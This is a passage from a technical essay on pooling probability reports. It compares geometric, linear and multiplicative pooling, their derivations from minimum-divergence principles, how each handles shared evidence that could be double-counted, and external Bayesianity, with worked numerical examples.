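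Johnson and Shore (1983) corrected the proof in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, acknowledging that the four axioms are not enough when the number of outcomes is finite, as it is in most pooling problems. They added a fifth axiom, requiring the starting distribution to stay the same if it already fits the new information. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2019) identified a one-parameter family of entropies that the axioms allow. The uniqueness claim is therefore open to dispute even for the problem Shore and Johnson set out to solve.

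A more basic difficulty for pooling is that the axioms govern a procedure with two inputs, a starting distribution and a constraint. *Properties of cross-entropy minimization* describes the method's scope in the same way. None of the axioms covers a second starting distribution, a weight, or a sum of gains. With no constraint, the fifth axiom gives back the starting distribution p, so applying the principle to each detective's report separately gives back the same two reports. Similar requirements exist for pooling rules, including external Bayesianity, but they need their own defence.

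### Several starting distributions

Fantacci (2015), in *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks*, a University of Florence thesis supervised by Battistelli and Chisci, treats each source's reported distribution pᵢ as a starting point. D(q‖pᵢ) is then the information gained by moving from pᵢ to q, and the geometric pool minimizes the weighted sum of these gains. Fantacci calls this "coherent with" Kullback's principle and cites Jaynes's advice that an honest probability assignment "does not permit one to draw any conclusions not warranted by the data". This caution is appealing because, in a network with loops, a sensor's data can come back to it through its neighbours. The exact Bayesian correction requires each pair of neighbours to know what information they share, which Fantacci considers impossible to track in a large practical network.

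"Coherent with" is weaker than "follows from", and adding up the gains is a new step. "Smallest gain" has a clear meaning when there is one starting distribution, but with two, moving a candidate closer to one can move it further from the other, so someone has to decide how to trade off the gains. For the earlier reports of 50% and 99%, minimising the equally weighted sum of the gains gave a pool of 91%, while minimising the larger gain gave 85%.

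A weaker requirement still leads to geometric pooling. Suppose we reject a pool only if some other distribution has a smaller gain from at least one source and no larger gain from any. The distributions that survive are exactly the geometric pools, one for each choice of weights, because D(q‖pᵢ) is strictly convex in q. For the detectives who report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the linear pool fails because its gain from each report is 0.250, while the geometric pool's is 0.236. Anyone who accepts information gain as the right measure will therefore want some geometric pool, even if they object to summing the gains.

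Jaynes's advice supports the geometric pool less well. A noncommittal distribution is normally spread out, and the geometric pool is often less spread out than the linear pool. If the detectives become surer and report (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.30, 0.69), the linear pool has an entropy of 1.096 nats, almost the maximum for three outcomes, while the geometric pool has only 0.90. The geometric pool gives B a probability of 64%, although neither detective goes above 30%. A defender can reply that each detective has nearly excluded one of the other two suspects, and that if both are right, only B remains. That may be so, but the reply depends on trusting both exclusions, which is a judgement about the detectives' evidence and has little to do with caution.

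The meaning of "the data" is also unclear. Two reports of 90%, from an even prior, justify 90% if both sources read the same study and nearly 99% if they read unrelated ones. The smallest-gain rule gives 90% in both cases, because moving to that higher figure would mean an information gain of 0.066 nats relative to each source.

### Keeping one starting distribution

It is possible to derive the geometric pool without leaving Kullback's original setting. Start from p₁ alone, and suppose we know the average of log(p₁(x)/p₂(x)) under the distribution we are looking for. Call that average k. Putting this log-ratio in place of f in the general solution gives

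q(x) = c · p₁(x) · (p₁(x)/p₂(x))^λ = c · p₁(x)^(1+λ) · p₂(x)^(−λ)

which is a weighted geometric mean, with w = 1 + λ as the weight on the first source and 1 − w on the second. The exponents sum to one automatically.

For the milder pair of detectives, the log-ratio is 1.79 for A, 0 for B and −1.79 for C, so k = 0 requires only that A and C be equally probable. The distributions (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both meet this condition, as do many others. Of these, the closest to the first detective's report is (0.31, 0.38, 0.31), the geometric pool with equal weights.

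Starting from p₁ or p₂ leads to the same pool, although the second source appears only in the constraint. That constraint is D(q‖p₂) − D(q‖p₁) = k, so the two gains differ by a constant among the distributions that satisfy it, and whichever q minimises one also minimises the other. Each additional source adds one more constraint of this kind, and the solution is still a geometric pool.

In the constraint, k is source 1's expected advantage over source 2 under the logarithmic score if outcomes follow q. Someone with long track records for both sources might estimate it, and k = 0 would suit two sources that score equally well. As k falls from D(p₁‖p₂) to −D(p₂‖p₁), which for these detectives means from 0.896 to −0.896, the weight on source 1 falls from one to zero. Outside that range, one exponent is negative and the result no longer lies between the two reports.

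People who pool reports rarely know k. They choose the weights directly, and in doing so they assume a value of k, perhaps without noticing. For example, equal weights on reports of 50% and 99% give 91%, which amounts to assuming that the 99% source will outscore the other by 0.26 on average. For yes-or-no questions, the constraint alone determines q, so there is nothing left to minimise. Minimising information gain affects the result only when there are three or more outcomes.

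### One starting distribution over sources and answers

Kárný (2025), in *Optimized Geometric Pooling of Probabilities for Information Fusion and Forgetting*, found another way to keep a single starting distribution. Imagine that one of the sources has the best description of the matter, and let w₀ᵢ be the prior probability that it is source i. Together with the reports, these probabilities define a joint distribution over two things, the label of the best source and the answer. The pair (i, x) has probability w₀ᵢpᵢ(x). Kárný then looks for the joint distribution closest to this one in which the label and the answer are independent, so that a single distribution q describes the answer whichever source is best. For a candidate with label probabilities wᵢ and answer probabilities q(x), the divergence from the starting point is

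D(w‖w₀) + w₁D(q‖p₁) + … + wₙD(q‖pₙ)

The argument has now produced the weighted sum of gains without assuming it. The best q is the geometric pool, and because w is also free, the principle determines the weights too.

This answers the complaint about adding up gains, but it has two drawbacks. In Kullback's setting the constraint is something one has learnt, whereas here the person doing the pooling supplies it. In Kárný's words, it "expresses the wish to construct a single representative". The constraint also falls outside Shore and Johnson's theorem, which deals with constraints that define a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two distributions that satisfy the constraint also satisfies it. Here the constraint is that label and answer are independent, and a mixture of two distributions that satisfy it generally does not.

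Kárný states that the best weights are unique, but because the total is not always convex, this can fail. The claim holds for the milder detectives with equal prior weights, where the method returns one half each. For the surer pair, equal weights give a total of 0.763, while weights of about 0.93 and 0.07 give a lower total of 0.630, and by symmetry so do 0.07 and 0.93. One of these solutions gives A 62% and the other gives C 62%, and the method has no way to choose between them. This can happen because the second derivative of the total, by Kárný's own formula, includes a subtracted term for the variance of the log-ratio between the reports, so it can be negative when the sources disagree strongly.

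### The same principle, invoked for the linear pool

Battistelli and Chisci have also used the principle of minimum discrimination information to argue for the linear pool. In work with Gao, they present minimum information loss, the criterion that yields the linear pool, as another application of the principle. *Fusion of labeled RFS densities with minimum information loss* also derives both pools from it.

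Read strictly, Kullback's principle favours the geometric pool, because it puts the unknown distribution first in D(q‖p) and the starting distribution second. The linear pool's criterion reverses them. The reversed order follows from a principle for a different task, approximating a known distribution p by a simpler distribution a. Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, calls this the approximation principle, which selects the a with the smallest D(p‖a). The order matters even without pooling. Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues, in *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, trace two special cases of the minimum cross-entropy approach to the asymmetry of the divergence. With a uniform starting distribution, one order yields the distribution with maximum entropy, and the other yields the one with the largest sum of log-probabilities.

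The choice between the pools depends on what the reports are. If they are positions the sources might move from, the principle gives the geometric pool, for some set of weights. If one of them is the true distribution and nobody knows which, the pool has to stand in for that unknown report, and the principle gives the linear pool. The principle does not determine which description fits a given panel of experts.

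### Kárný's rule for choosing between the pools

In the 2026 paper, Kárný proposes a way to decide. He again starts from a single distribution, this time a prior over the answers. He treats the reports as constraints by assuming that the unknown distribution lies within some divergence β of each report, and he looks for the tightest bounds that any distribution can satisfy. Unlike the independence requirement of the 2025 paper, these constraints define convex sets, so the argument stays closer to the original principle.

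Kárný then divides the possible answers into regions according to which reports cover them, meaning give them positive probability. Within each region, he geometrically pools the prior and the reports that cover that region. Any distribution is a weighted sum of its parts in separate regions, so the regional results combine linearly. The rule is a geometric pool when every report covers every answer, since there is then only one region, and a linear pool when no two reports overlap. In Kárný's example, two reports on a scale from 0 to 15 overlap only in the middle, and the combined distribution gives 68% to the middle and 11% and 21% to the ends. A geometric pool would have put all the probability in the middle.

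The rule handles easy cases better than hard ones because it depends on whether a probability is exactly zero. A sensor with a bell-curve error gives every position a positive density, so two such sensors centred on −2.5 and +2.5 have only one region. The rule therefore pools them geometrically, even though each assigns almost no probability to the area around the other's position. Changing a reported probability from 0 to 0.0001 could switch the rule from one pool to the other. The rule also uses only the shape of each report within a region. It calculates a region's probability from its prior probability, reduced according to how far the pooled shape departs from the prior there, so a source that is 99% sure the answer lies in one region cannot convey this directly.

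### The best guaranteed improvement

The logarithmic score gives a reason to use the geometric pool that doesn't depend on Kullback's principle. The forecaster in the previous section, who hires experts and keeps the difference between the scores, makes the same profit for every outcome by submitting the geometric pool. Neyman and Roughgarden also interpret this result without payments. Someone who has several reports and no further knowledge could pick one at random, with the weights as probabilities. Using the geometric pool instead raises the expected score by −log Z for every outcome, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement.

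In their example, one weather model gives a 0.1% chance that a hurricane will hit a city and another gives 20%. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 10% and the geometric pool about 1.6%. The geometric pool's log score is 0.096 higher than the average of the two models' scores, whether or not the hurricane hits. The linear pool's log score is 1.96 higher than that average if the hurricane hits, but only 0.006 higher if it doesn't.

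Neyman and Roughgarden favour the geometric pool here because a well-calibrated model that gives a very low probability must have good evidence, which a less informed model's 20% should not outweigh. This is a reason to trust the lower figure in particular. The geometric pool's guarantee depends on the scoring rule rather than on this argument, and under the quadratic score the linear pool has the guarantee instead.

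A guarantee also protects against the worst case, which may not be the likely one. If the true chance of a hit is above about 4.6%, the linear pool has the better expected score. An emergency planner who suspects that the 0.1% model leaves something out has good reason to give up the guarantee.

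## How does shared evidence get counted twice, and how does the geometric pool prevent it?

Engineers often choose the geometric pool because it does not double-count. Battistelli, Chisci and colleagues (2015) call it "inherently immune to double counting of data" in *Distributed fusion of multitarget densities and consensus PHD/CPHD filters*. *Distributed Multi-sensor Multi-view Fusion based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2019) attributes this immunity to minimising the sum of information gains. The claim is right, but it is easier to see by writing out what each report contains than from the minimisation.

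### The exponent on each item of evidence

Assume that the sources start from the same prior π, and that the evidence comes in separate items that are independent of one another given the true answer. (Two surveys that interviewed some of the same people would make three items: the interviews they have in common and the remainder of each survey.) Write Lⱼ(x) for the probability of item j if the answer is x. By Bayes' rule, source i's report is

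pᵢ(x) = c · π(x) × the product of Lⱼ(x) over the items j that source i holds

If we multiply n such reports together, the prior appears n times and each item appears once for every source that holds it, so an item that four sources hold gets an exponent of 4. Bayes' rule would give it that exponent only if four independent studies had each found the same thing.

In the geometric pool, source i's weight wᵢ becomes an exponent on everything in source i's report. Exponents add when we multiply, so

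g(x) = c · π(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × the product of Lⱼ(x)^Wⱼ over all the items

where Wⱼ is the total weight of the sources that hold item j. The weights sum to one, so the prior gets an exponent of exactly one. Wⱼ is part of the same sum, so it cannot exceed one, and it reaches one only if every source with any weight holds the item. No item can therefore count more than once, whoever holds it, and the person pooling does not need to know who does. If ten sources have all read one study with a likelihood ratio of 4 and nothing else, and the prior odds are even, the product of their reports has odds of about a million to one, while the geometric pool has odds of 4 to 1.

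### An example with three sources

Suppose the prior odds on a claim are even and there are three items of evidence. Item a is a published trial with a likelihood ratio of 4, which all three sources have read. Item b is a conference talk with a ratio of 3, which sources 1 and 2 attended. Item c is an unpublished dataset with a ratio of 2, which only source 3 has seen. Sources 1 and 2 each report odds of 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92%, and source 3 reports 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. Someone with all the evidence would have odds of 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 to 1, or 96%.

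The table gives the exponent on each item under four ways of combining the evidence.

| | Full evidence | Product of reports | Product, with a divided out twice | Geometric pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item a (ratio 4, all sources) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Item b (ratio 3, sources 1 and 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Item c (ratio 2, source 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Combined odds | 24:1 | 1152:1 | 72:1 | 10.5:1 |
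| Probability | 96% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 91.3% |

The product overstates the odds 48-fold because it counts the trial three times and the talk twice. The geometric pool counts the trial once and gives the talk a weight of 2/3 and the remaining item a weight of 1/3, so its odds are 4 × 3^(2/3) × 2^(1/3), or about 10.5, less than half the correct odds of 24. The true chance that the claim is false is 4%, but the geometric pool gives 8.7% and the product gives less than 0.1%.

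The fourth column shows the result of correcting only for the trial, which all three sources have read. Dividing by 4 twice removes the extra copies of the trial, but the talk still counts twice because two of the sources attended it.

### Dividing out a known overlap

If the pooler knows exactly what two sources share, there is a complete remedy, which Chong, Mori and Chang developed for networks of sensors:

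q(x) = c · p₁(x) × p₂(x) ÷ p₁₂(x)

Here p₁₂ is the distribution given only the evidence that both sources have. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, explains the formula by splitting each report into a common part and an exclusive part. Dividing by p₁₂ removes the extra copy of the common part, just as the multiplicative pool removes the extra copy of a shared prior.

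With more sources, the pooler can combine them in steps. Sources 1 and 2 hold the same evidence, so their common distribution is 12:1 and the first step gives 12 × 12 ÷ 12 = 12. This result shares only the trial with source 3, so the second step gives 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24, which is correct. Each step requires the overlap between the next source and everything combined so far. Alternatively, a single formula multiplies the reports, divides by the overlap of each pair, and multiplies by the overlap of all three, giving 1152 ÷ (12 × 4 × 4) × 4 = 24. This formula requires a distribution for every group of sources that might share evidence, and ten sources form 1,013 groups of two or more.

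In a sensor network, the remedy requires a *pedigree*, a record of where each piece of information came from and where it has been. Ahmed notes that exact methods are straightforward when every member is directly connected to every other, or when the network is a tree, with only one route between any two members. In a tree, anything that two neighbours have exchanged must have crossed the link between them, so a record kept on that link (a *channel filter*) is enough. In other networks, information can arrive by several routes, and the records become cumbersome. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) assumes either a full pedigree or a tree.

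Shared evidence is harder to remove when the target is moving. Sensors that use the same model of an aircraft's motion share information even if they have never exchanged a message. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) adds that each sensor merges old data into its current estimate, which makes the shared information difficult to extract afterwards when the motion is nonlinear.

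Records can also go wrong. Suppose source 1 sends its 12:1 report to source 3 and the message gets lost. Source 1 now has a record that both sources hold the evidence from the trial and the talk. When source 3's 8:1 report arrives, source 1 computes 12 × 8 ÷ 12 = 8, which removes the evidence from the talk even though source 1 attended it. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* tested this kind of failure in 50 simulated runs of robots that tracked targets and their own positions, with half of the messages lost. The loss left the two ends of a link with different records of their common data. Covariance intersection, the Gaussian form of the geometric pool, keeps no such record, and losing messages affected it relatively little.

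Panels of experts are usually less able than robots to identify the evidence they share, because few people could list everything that has shaped their opinion, let alone say which of it their colleagues have also read.

### The same fact in the objective

The information gains show why the geometric pool behaves like this. Let Eᵢ(x) be the product of the likelihoods of source i's items, so that pᵢ is π times Eᵢ, rescaled. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives

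D(q‖pᵢ) = D(q‖π) − Σₓ q(x) log Eᵢ(x) + a constant

The first term is a charge for moving away from the prior, and the second is a reward for moving towards answers that fit source i's evidence. Bayes' rule balances one charge against one reward for each item of evidence. Summing the gains over n sources gives n charges. If each source's evidence is private, there is still only one reward per item, so the sum has n − 1 charges too many. The correct objective refunds them:

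D(q‖p₁) + … + D(q‖pₙ) − (n − 1) D(q‖π)

Its minimiser is the multiplicative pool, whose two-source version appeared earlier. The geometric pool with equal weights minimises the same sum without the refund. When every source holds the same evidence, each reward appears n times, so the rewards and charges balance and the answer is exact. When only one source holds an item, there is one reward against n charges, so the item gets an exponent of 1/n.

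Subtracting the divergence from the prior changes the answer for the earlier pair of 90% reports from an even prior. If the reports rest on private evidence, the right answer is nearly 99%. The geometric pool stays at 90% because that matches both reports exactly, while 99% diverges from each by 0.066 nats. The divergence from the prior is 0.627 nats for 99% and 0.368 for 90%. Subtracting it gives totals of 2 × 0.066 − 0.627 = −0.495 for 99% and −0.368 for 90%, so 99% now has the lower total.

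When sources overlap only partially, the amount subtracted must match what they share. In the three-source example, subtracting one gain measured from the 12:1 distribution (what sources 1 and 2 share) and one measured from the 4:1 distribution (what they share with source 3) gives 24:1. A pooler who cannot specify these terms cannot write down the correct objective. The geometric pool omits them, which avoids subtracting too much.

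### How much private evidence the pool loses

Preventing double-counting this way also gives too little weight to evidence held by few sources. In the three-source example, pooling sources 1 and 2 alone gives 12:1. Adding source 3 lowers this to 10.5:1, even though source 3 rates the claim very likely and adds new evidence in its favour. If source 3 had read only the trial and reported 4:1, the pool would have dropped to 8.3:1.

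On a yes-or-no question, the geometric pool averages the sources' log-odds, so it can never be more confident than the most confident source. In the example, no choice of weights reaches 24:1, because the exponents on the talk (w₁ + w₂) and the dataset (w₃) sum to one, and raising one lowers the other. The pool reaches at most 12:1, by ignoring source 3. Letting the weights sum to more than one would raise this limit, but shared evidence could then count more than once. With three or more outcomes, the pooled probability of one outcome can exceed the probability that every source gave it, as it did for suspect B, but the odds between any two outcomes still lie within the range of the sources' odds.

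The pool in the example is less confident than it should be only because all the evidence points the same way. Suppose source 3's dataset had counted against the claim, with a ratio of 1 to 20. Source 3 would then report odds of 1 to 5, and the full evidence would put the claim at 37.5%. The equal-weight geometric pool gives 75%, because it gives the dataset only a third of its full weight. Undercounting a piece of evidence moves the pool towards whatever the remaining evidence supports, which can make it too confident.

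Ahmed describes an extreme case in which one platform switches its sensors off while another collects a large amount of data. The Chernoff weights, which put the pool equally far from both reports, would still treat the two platforms as if each had as much new information as the other. In the earlier example, the reports were 50% and 99%. If the 50% source has no evidence and is reporting an even prior, the right answer is 99%, but equal weights give 91% and the Chernoff weights give 85%.

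Geometric pooling can also lose nearly all of one source's evidence. In a simulation in *Distributed Multi-sensor Multi-view Fusion based on Generalized Covariance Intersection*, each of two sensors could see only part of the area, and each of two targets was visible to only one sensor. Geometric pooling tracked the targets substantially worse than a single sensor did. Each sensor's information was represented as a density of targets over the area, which was close to zero wherever the sensor had detected nothing, including places it could not see. Multiplying by a number close to zero nearly erased the other sensor's target. This is more than undercounting, because the pool treated the absence of observations as evidence that no target was there. The proposed fix keeps any target outside the other sensor's field of view and pools geometrically only where both sensors can see.

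### When the geometric pool is exactly right

In the simplest case, all the sources hold the same evidence. If they also agree on what it means, every report is already correct and pooling adds nothing. The pool is more useful when they interpret the evidence differently. Suppose two sources have read the same trial, and one takes its likelihood ratio to be 4 while the other takes it to be 9. With equal weights, the pool uses the geometric mean, 6, and still counts the trial once.

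Geometric pooling can also be right when sources exaggerate. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) considers two models with private evidence, each of which doubles the log-odds that its evidence justifies, so that evidence worth 4:1 leads to a report of 16:1. Geometric pooling halves both reported log-odds and adds them, which gives the correct answer. With n sources, the reported log-odds would have to be n times too large for this to work. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way, but there is no particular reason for the exaggeration to match the number of sources.

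Tammet and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by simulating a gambler who bets at even odds and splits all their money between the two outcomes according to the pooled probability. They calculated how much more slowly the money grows than it would with the correct probability. When the two models had private evidence and reported it accurately, the multiplicative pool lost nothing and the geometric pool lost 0.070 bits per round. After 100 rounds, that loss would leave the gambler with 1/128 of the money they would have had using the correct probability. When both models doubled their log-odds, the geometric pool lost nothing and the multiplicative pool lost 0.118 bits per round.

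In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a case where you and a colleague want to know how often a coin lands heads, and start from the same prior over the possible rates. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. The geometric pool of your two distributions over the rate is the distribution you would hold after 50 heads in 100 tosses. Only one of you holds each toss as evidence, so the exponent rule gives each toss an exponent of one half, which reduces 100 heads in 200 tosses to 50 in 100. The pool is centred in the right place but is too wide. From a flat prior, its standard deviation is 0.049, compared with 0.035 for the full 200 tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe the pool as getting the direction of the evidence right while understating its force. The averaged sample would match your combined evidence only if you had both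 watched the same tosses.

If your priors differ, the result is the geometric pool of the priors, updated on the averaged sample. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that you may want your colleague's data but would rather keep your own prior.

Geometric pooling doesn't weaken private evidence that only rules answers out. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and you see the first toss land heads while your colleague sees the second land tails. The likelihood of what you saw is one for the sequences that begin with heads and zero for the others, and raising one or zero to any positive power leaves it unchanged. The pool correctly gives heads-tails a probability of one. Pettigrew and Weisberg credit the general result to Baccelli and Stewart, who offered it as an argument for geometric pooling. They are not much impressed by the argument, since other rules, including a pool based on the harmonic mean,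 do the same. If a colleague tells you their probability for every possible sequence, you can also usually work out what they saw from the sequences they give a probability of zero.

Sources can also make the pool exact by exaggerating their evidence before pooling. Igor Douven had simulated groups whose members each toss a coin privately, update, and then pool their opinions geometrically. In the most accurate groups, members departed from Bayes' rule by giving a bonus to whichever hypothesis best fitted their own tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg ran similar simulations with 50 people and found the same. Their explanation is that pooling cuts each toss to a fiftieth of its force, so overreacting beforehand makes up for some of the loss. They propose that each person instead update as if they had seen every toss 50 times. When all 50 pool with equal weights, each toss then has an exponent of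 50 × 1/50 = 1, and nobody could do better on average. However, this relies on every toss being private. If two people saw the same toss, it would count twice, which is the problem the geometric pool was supposed to solve.

### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information, for instance after a panel has discussed it thoroughly, and multiplicative pooling when each person's information is private apart from a fixed shared background.

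Dietrich and List consider what should happen to the pool when new evidence arrives. If everyone learns it, its likelihood enters all n reports, and the geometric pool gives it an exponent of w₁ + … + wₙ = 1. Updating before or after pooling therefore gives the same result, a property called external Bayesianity. If only one person learns it, the pool should be the same as if that person had told the whole group after pooling. Dietrich and List call this *individualwise Bayesianity* and prove that only multiplicative pooling satisfies it. Any report can be reached from a uniform distribution by updating on a likelihood equal to the report itself. If n uniform reports are replaced one at a time, each new report must therefore multiply the pool, so the final pool must be the product of the reports times some fixed factor. If nobody has any private information, the pool should equal the shared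 prior π, which makes the factor 1 ÷ π^(n−1).

They also combine the two rules for people whose priors differ because they read the same background information differently. The priors rest on shared information, so the group pools them geometrically. It then multiplies the result by each person's report divided by that person's prior. This ratio isolates the person's private evidence. The method treats shared and private information correctly, but the group has to know each person's prior as well as their report.

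The three-source example falls between the two cases. If we treat the trial as shared background, so that everyone's prior is 4:1, the multiplicative rule gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 to 1, as in the table's fourth column. Dietrich and List acknowledge that neither rule is justified when only some members share an item, and they refer to a more complicated recursive construction by Dietrich. They add that multiplicative pooling also fails if different people's private evidence is correlated.

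Tammet and colleagues tested two sources that shared some of their evidence. Both saw one common observation, which was right 80% of the time, and each saw a private one, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers raised both reports to the same exponent, where one half gives the geometric pool and one gives the multiplicative pool. The best exponent they tried, 0.6, still lost 0.044 bits per round because the right exponent depends on what the sources see. The shared observation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each private one has a ratio of 3. Suppose the prior is even and the shared observation favours "yes". If both private observations also favour "yes", each source reports odds of 12:1, the full evidence supports 36:1, and the right exponent is 0.72. If the private observations disagree, they cancel, the full evidence supports 4:1, and the right exponent is 0.5. If both favour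 "no", each source weighs the shared observation against one contrary observation and reports 4:3, or 57% for "yes". The full evidence includes both contrary observations and puts "yes" at 31%, which no positive exponent can produce from two reports of 57%.

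## Does linear pooling count shared evidence twice?

When every source holds the same evidence, the linear pool counts it once, or slightly less than once if the sources differ in other ways. Double-counting comes from multiplying the sources' reports, and both linear and geometric averaging avoid it. When everyone sees new evidence, the geometric pool gives the same answer whether the update happens before or after pooling, but the linear pool generally does not.

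### Averaging keeps one copy of a shared item

Suppose every source holds an item of evidence with likelihood L(x), independent of their other evidence once the answer is fixed. Let rᵢ be the report source i would have given without it. By Bayes' rule,

pᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) · L(x) ÷ mᵢ

where mᵢ, the sum of rᵢ(x)L(x) over the outcomes, is the probability that source i gave to the evidence before seeing it. The linear pool is then

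w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x) = L(x) × [(w₁/m₁) r₁(x) + … + (wₙ/mₙ) rₙ(x)]

L(x) comes out of the sum as a single factor, however many sources hold the item.

In the earlier example, all three sources had read a trial with a likelihood ratio of 4. Without it, they would have reported odds of 3:1, 3:1 and 2:1. The expression in brackets averages these reports, with slightly more weight on the third, and gives odds of 2.58 to 1. Multiplying by 4 for the trial gives 10.3 to 1, or 91.2%. The geometric pool gave 10.5 to 1, or 91.3%. Both pools count the trial correctly but give odds well below the 24 to 1 that the full evidence supports, because they underweight evidence that only some sources hold.

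Both pools also return a unanimous report unchanged, as do many other rules, such as taking the median or the highest report. Avoiding double-counting is therefore a reason not to multiply reports, but not a reason to choose the geometric pool over the linear one. In the engineering literature, Li, Fan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Second Order Statistics Analysis and Comparison between Arithmetic and Geometric Average Fusion* that arithmetic averaging also avoids double-counting.

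For a yes-or-no question we can work out exactly how much force the linear pool gives to evidence. A weak piece of evidence that adds a small amount δ to source i's log-odds raises its probability by about pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δ. If everyone sees the evidence, the pooled probability l rises by the weighted average of these amounts, and dividing by l(1 − l) converts the rise back to log-odds. The pool's log-odds therefore move by δ times

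[w₁p₁(1 − p₁) + … + wₙpₙ(1 − pₙ)] ÷ [l(1 − l)] = 1 − V ÷ [l(1 − l)]

where V is the weighted variance of the reports. This fraction is one when the sources agree and less than one when they differ. For equally weighted reports of 90% and 50%, V is 0.04 and l(1 − l) is 0.21, so the pool gives the evidence 81% of its force. If only some sources see the evidence, the sum has fewer terms and the fraction is smaller. Strong evidence acts like many weak pieces in a row, so the limit applies to it as well.

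In the geometric pool, evidence gets a fraction of its full force equal to the total weight of the sources that hold it. In the linear pool, that fraction also depends on how sure those sources already are. With equally weighted reports of 50% and 99%, weak evidence held only by the 50% source gets 66% of its force, while weak evidence held only by the 99% source gets less than 3%. This is because the linear pool averages probabilities, and doubling the odds of a source that is already 99% sure raises its probability by only half a percentage point.

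### Updating before or after pooling

The reports in the three-source example differed only a little, so the two pools nearly agreed. Now suppose two equally weighted sources have priors of 50% and 10%, and both see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9. The first source goes from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the second goes from 1 to 9 to even odds, or 50%. We can pool these updated probabilities, or pool the priors and then update the result.

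| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 70% | 79% |
| Geometric pool | 75% | 75% |
| Plain product of the reports | 90% | 50% |

Suppose two sources have priors of 50% and 10%, and both see the same evidence, which multiplies the odds by 9. Their updated reports are 90% and 50%, and the linear pool of these is their average, 70%. If the sources pool their priors first, they get 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, which the evidence raises to 27 to 7, or 79%. The geometric pool of the updated reports has odds of √(9 × 1) = 3. The geometric pool of the priors has odds of √(1 × 1/9) = 1/3, which the evidence also raises to 3. The plain product counts the evidence once if the sources pool first and twice if they update first.

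The geometric pool passes this test for any evidence and any reports, so it has external Bayesianity. To prove it, replace each report pᵢ(x) with its updated version, pᵢ(x)L(x)/mᵢ, and take the weighted product:

[p₁(x)L(x)/m₁]^w₁ × … × [pₙ(x)L(x)/mₙ]^wₙ = L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ × a constant

The exponents sum to one, so the first factor is L(x). The mᵢ do not depend on x, so rescaling removes the constant they form. The result is the geometric pool of the original reports multiplied by L(x) and rescaled, which is the same as pooling first and then updating.

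In the linear pool the mᵢ do not cancel. Updating the pool of the original reports gives

L(x) · [w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)] ÷ m = (w₁m₁/m) × (updated p₁) + … + (wₙmₙ/m) × (updated pₙ)

where m is the weighted average of the mᵢ. This is also a linear pool of the updated reports, but source i's weight has changed from wᵢ to wᵢmᵢ/m. Sources that found the evidence more probable in advance gain influence. In the example, suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim was true and 10% if it was false. The 50% source then gave it a probability of 0.5, and the 10% source gave it 0.18. Pooling first amounts to changing the weights from one half each to 0.74 and 0.26, and 0.74 × 90% + 0.26 × 50% is 79%. Updating first leaves the weights alone and gives 70%.

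With three or more outcomes, the order of pooling and updating can change which outcome the linear pool ranks as most likely. Suppose the two detectives report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for suspects A, B and C, and both learn that C has a perfect alibi. If they update first, they hold (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.25, 0.75, 0), and the linear pool makes B the likelier culprit, at 54%. If they pool first, they get (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), and removing C makes A the likelier culprit, at 54%. The geometric pool gives B 55% in either order.

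Dietrich and List object to this dependence on timing because it invites manipulation. If a committee will act only when its probability exceeds 75%, someone who wants it to act can hold back the evidence in the first example until the members have pooled. They add that this person might only want to improve the group's opinion.

The objection applies only to evidence that is the same for everyone. When people's evidence is private, Dietrich and List do not require the pooling rule to be externally Bayesian, or even to preserve a unanimous report.

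### Which rules have the property?

Geometric pooling with fixed weights is not the only externally Bayesian rule, even among rules that preserve a unanimous report. Dietrich and List note that the weights can depend on the reports, as long as updating every report on the same evidence leaves the weights unchanged. On a yes-or-no question, for example, the rule "adopt the highest probability of yes" is externally Bayesian and preserves unanimity, though few people would want to use it. Common evidence shifts every source's log-odds by the same amount, so it never changes which source is most confident of "yes".

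In 1984, Christian Genest found a condition that excludes such rules. Apart from rescaling, the pooled probability of an outcome must depend only on the probabilities that the sources give to that outcome, with the same formula for every outcome. Koliander and colleagues call this the *likelihood principle*. It excludes the highest-report rule because taking the highest probability of "yes" means taking the lowest probability of "no", so the two outcomes have different formulas. In Koliander and colleagues' version of the theorem, which covers probability densities that are positive everywhere, a rule satisfies both the likelihood principle and external Bayesianity if and only if it is a geometric pool with fixed weights that sum to one.

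The formula uses powers because it must meet two requirements. First, if evidence multiplies every source's density at a point by the same factor, the formula must multiply the pooled density there by that factor. Second, the constants mᵢ, which differ between sources, must drop out after rescaling. All means in the Hölder family, including the arithmetic and harmonic means, meet the first requirement, but only the weighted geometric mean meets both.

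Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) allowed the formula to differ from one outcome to another. With external Bayesianity, this weaker condition leads to

q(x) = c · ξ(x) · p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

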